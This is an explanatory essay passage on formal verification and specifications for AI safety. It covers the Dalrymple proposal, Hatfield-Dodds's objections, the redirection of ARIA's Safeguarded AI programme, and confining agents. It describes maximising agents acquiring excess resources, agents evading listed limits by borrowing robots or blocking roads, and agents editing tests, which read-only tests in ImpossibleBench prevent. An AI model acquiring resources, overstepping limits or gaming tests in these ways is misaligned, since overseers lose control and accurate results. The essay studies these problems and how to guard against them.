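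The specification can use terms that no sensor measures. "Harm" might depend on how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. There is no camera to fool during the proof, but somebody has to define the term over the states of the model. Where nobody can, the paper allows a neural network to supply the term's meaning inside a logical formula. A strong search for plans that satisfy the formula could then find plans that the network mislabels, as in the photograph problem.

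The model can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The proof does not establish the value of ε, which has to be justified separately.

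### Objections to the proposal

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, criticises such proposals in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. One of his objections is that a neural network's weights are intractable to reason about. Even a small model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant.

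This is a strong objection to proving theorems about a language model. But like SpecGuard, the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal can check an AI system's output, such as a plan or a program, without analyzing the system's internals.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection to world models is harder to answer. He argues that a proof relative to a model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

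Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure that it does by any other method. The first point is sound, but the second is too strong, because a million miles of test driving provide evidence about real roads without anyone having modelled them. They accept such evidence but warn that it expires when conditions change, for example if people start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars. A world model can go out of date in the same way.

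A better reply is that a useful model can allow a range of possibilities that includes the truth, without predicting exactly what will happen. For a pedestrian, the model might allow any movement at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the car avoids the pedestrian in every such case. The proof then covers all pedestrians who stay within that limit, however unpredictable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to interpret.

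The drawback, familiar from synthesis, is that fewer goals are realizable when the environment is allowed to do more. For example, a car that must allow for anyone stepping off the kerb at any moment may never get down a busy street. The range of possible effects is even wider for a chatbot. Nobody knows how to list all the ways a sentence might affect its readers, and a model that allows every effect can't be used to prove that the sentence is harmless. The paper acknowledges that "harmful advice" is very difficult to specify.

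The difficulty of proving that a DNA synthesis machine is safe depends on what the proof must cover. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to prove their products safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues include a modest version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which could work by comparing each order with a list. Their ambitious version rejects any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to health and accepts beneficial ones. Hatfield-Dodds's objection barely affects the modest version, but the ambitious one needs much of the missing biology.

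Dalrymple and colleagues give another argument for feasibility: an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that would require the world to be predictable enough to model. They may be right, but this might not help the verifier, because the system's model might exist only in its weights, where no expert could audit it. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that good prediction isn't enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, which is a question about causes.

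Even a sound proof about an accurate model helps only if it describes the machine in use. A buyer who receives a certificate with a synthesizer can check the proof, but she can't easily check that the circuits match the design in the proof. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, treats this as an open problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

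### A change of course

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits under mathematical safety guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

The plan revised in May 2026 is less ambitious about consensus. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by improving modelling and verification tools, and has moved £18 million to that work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

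ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It doesn't report that the world models failed, and existing projects on physical systems continue. Still, the new focus is the area where the objections are weakest. "The function returns a sorted list" is a statement about a computer's memory, so a program can label it reliably, and the definition of the programming language largely serves as the world model. Evidence that proofs work for software won't show that they work for power grids or people.

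### The price of one more nine

Assume now that the labels and the model are accurate. The courier company can send copies of a document with several robots, each of which independently has a 0.9 probability of arriving on time. The probability that at least one of n robots arrives on time is then 1 − 0.1ⁿ.

| Robots sent | Probability of F delivered | 100 points per delivery, minus 1 per robot |
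|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 97 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 96.9 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 95.99 |

An agent that maximises the probability of F delivered always prefers to send one more robot. Sending a third robot raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, which prevents nine failures in a thousand deliveries, and the agent will take that robot even if a hospital needs it. The formula doesn't mention robots, so using more of them doesn't lower the agent's score. An agent that maximises the reward function in the last column sends only two, because the third adds 0.9 points and subtracts 1.

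The difference comes from the penalty for each robot, not from the use of numbers. A reward function that gives 1 point for a delivery and nothing else ranks the options exactly as the formula does. An engineer can also limit the agent to two robots by adding G(robots ≤ 2) to the formula.

Philosophers and AI theorists have worried about this mainly in much more capable agents. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and protecting themselves. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the point to limited goals. An AI system told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, and its goal sets no limit on the effort it spends checking, so it could always gain a little by recounting them or building better counting equipment.

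The argument applies only to an agent that actually maximises, has options that add certainty, and can tell that they do. An agent that learns by trial and error usually can't tell. It would see about one failure in 1,000 deliveries with three robots and about one in 10,000 with four, so it would need thousands of runs to notice the difference. A planner that works out probabilities from a model can calculate the difference immediately. The concern therefore applies most clearly to the kind of agent that formal methods are best at building.

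This pressure disappears in the synthesis game, because a winning strategy succeeds in every case the model allows and no strategy can do better. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require specifications that a system could satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". This works if the program that picks the plan stops once it finds a proof. But an agent that is unsure the model is correct, and maximises its confidence that the goal is met, can still gain from a fourth robot after the verifier has approved its plan.

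### Thresholds and limits

The engineer could require a high enough probability instead of the highest, as in P(F delivered) ≥ 0.99. Two robots meet this threshold, so the agent no longer gains by sending a third. But two hundred robots also meet it, and the agent has no reason to prefer two. Bostrom makes this objection to an agent that only needs a 95% chance of success, since it might still choose a plan involving vast amounts of infrastructure.

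The obvious repair is to choose the cheapest plan that meets the threshold. This brings back a list of prices, although the engineer no longer has to decide how many robots a delivery is worth. It also encourages the agent to use up whatever risk the threshold allows. If the threshold is 0.95, the cheapest policy sends two robots five times out of nine and one robot otherwise:

5/9 × 0.99 + 4/9 × 0.9 = 0.95.

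That is harmless when the only risk is a late document. If the engineer writes that the robot may enter the flower bed with probability at most 0.01, a robot trying to save time will use that allowance to cut the corner on one trip in a hundred.

She can also add explicit limits, such as no purchases, no more than two robots, no access to files outside one folder and a one-hour time limit. These are safety properties, so any violation will appear in a log, and most are easy to label. But they limit only the resources she thought to list. An agent that can't buy a third robot might borrow one, or block a road to keep other traffic out of the way.

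Some researchers have therefore looked for a general limit on side effects. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that the AI system have no incentive to influence the external world. That might suit a system that only answers questions, but a courier has to influence the world to do its job. Ammann gives a more flexible example, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with the system doing nothing.

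Suppose a garden ornament has a 1% chance of breaking on a day without a courier, and the specification allows an increase of one percentage point. The courier must keep the chance of breakage at or below 2%, even if no clause mentions ornaments. Plain LTL can't express this comparison between the risk with the courier and the risk without it. The comparison also depends on the world model and on a label for which outcomes are harmful.

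The comparison with doing nothing can also be too lenient. If a power grid has a 40% chance of a blackout without a controller, a controller that raises the chance to 41% would pass the same test. In that case, the engineer needs to set an absolute limit on how much risk is acceptable.

### Dividing the work between formulas and rewards

Since formulas and rewards have different weaknesses, many designs use both. Formulas cover the constraints and the subtasks that a program can check, while rewards or learned preferences cover what nobody can define, such as a comfortable ride.

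Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car with a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority. Each rule can take any suitable form, such as a temporal formula, a probability limit or a cost function. Monitors check whether the car is still in conditions its world model covers. If it isn't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules.

The main advantage is that no gain in comfort can make up for a collision, just as Bloem and colleagues' arbiters could not break their logical requirement for a higher score. The engineer can also state some constraints about the whole system that she couldn't state about its parts. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car and the pedestrian never occupy the same place" is easy to write over the states of a simulator. The simulator supplies the labels, and the car's image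 classifier is tested as one more component.

Putting the rules in strict order can still cause trouble. If the first rule is to minimize the probability of a collision, nearly every choice changes that probability slightly, so the lower rules almost never matter and the car stays parked. If the first rule is to keep the probability below one in a million per trip, all the plans that meet it tie, and the car can choose between them on speed and comfort. A strict order therefore works best with thresholds at the top, although the lower rules will then push the car towards those thresholds.

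Adding a formula to a learned reward doesn't make the reward safer in situations the formula omits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data from most sources can't uniquely identify a person's reward function, and that people usually can't interpret a learned reward function. Suppose the courier maximises a learned measure of customer satisfaction subject to G ¬flower_bed. The formula protects the flowers, but the vegetable patch depends entirely on the learned measure, whose training data may not have included vegetable patches.

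The division is most useful when the constraints cover the worst outcomes and someone outside the agent controls the labels. Spending limits, deletions and network access meet these conditions better than "harm" or "honesty". Short constraints are also better because people often approve formulas that allow more than they think.

It also helps if something other than the agent enforces the constraint. The read-only tests in ImpossibleBench amounted to enforcing G ¬edit_tests. The operating system handles every attempt to write to a file, so it needs no classifier to recognise an edit.

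### Formal specifications for language-model agents

Most language-model agents still work from instructions in plain language. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything humans might want. On their scale, a text interpreted by an opaque AI system is at level 2. Formal specifications are most established where an agent's output is itself formal, as with the Dafny contracts and Lean certificates described earlier, but even there an agent can satisfy a weak contract with a useless program.

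ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that confine AI agents. Formal methods suit confinement well because a claim like "No data leaves this machine except through this channel" is about software, and a proof of it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. But the proof wouldn't show whether the messages sent through the channel are harmful.

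Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making general agents safe. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written programs at some tasks. He also points out that a tool becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

As AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have less reason to read them, since a small program can check each one. Ammann expects that trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Her programme is funding tools that search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the courier example, such a tool might find a run in which the camera reports a parcel but the doormat is empty, provided that its model treats the camera's report and the parcel's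 presence as separate facts.
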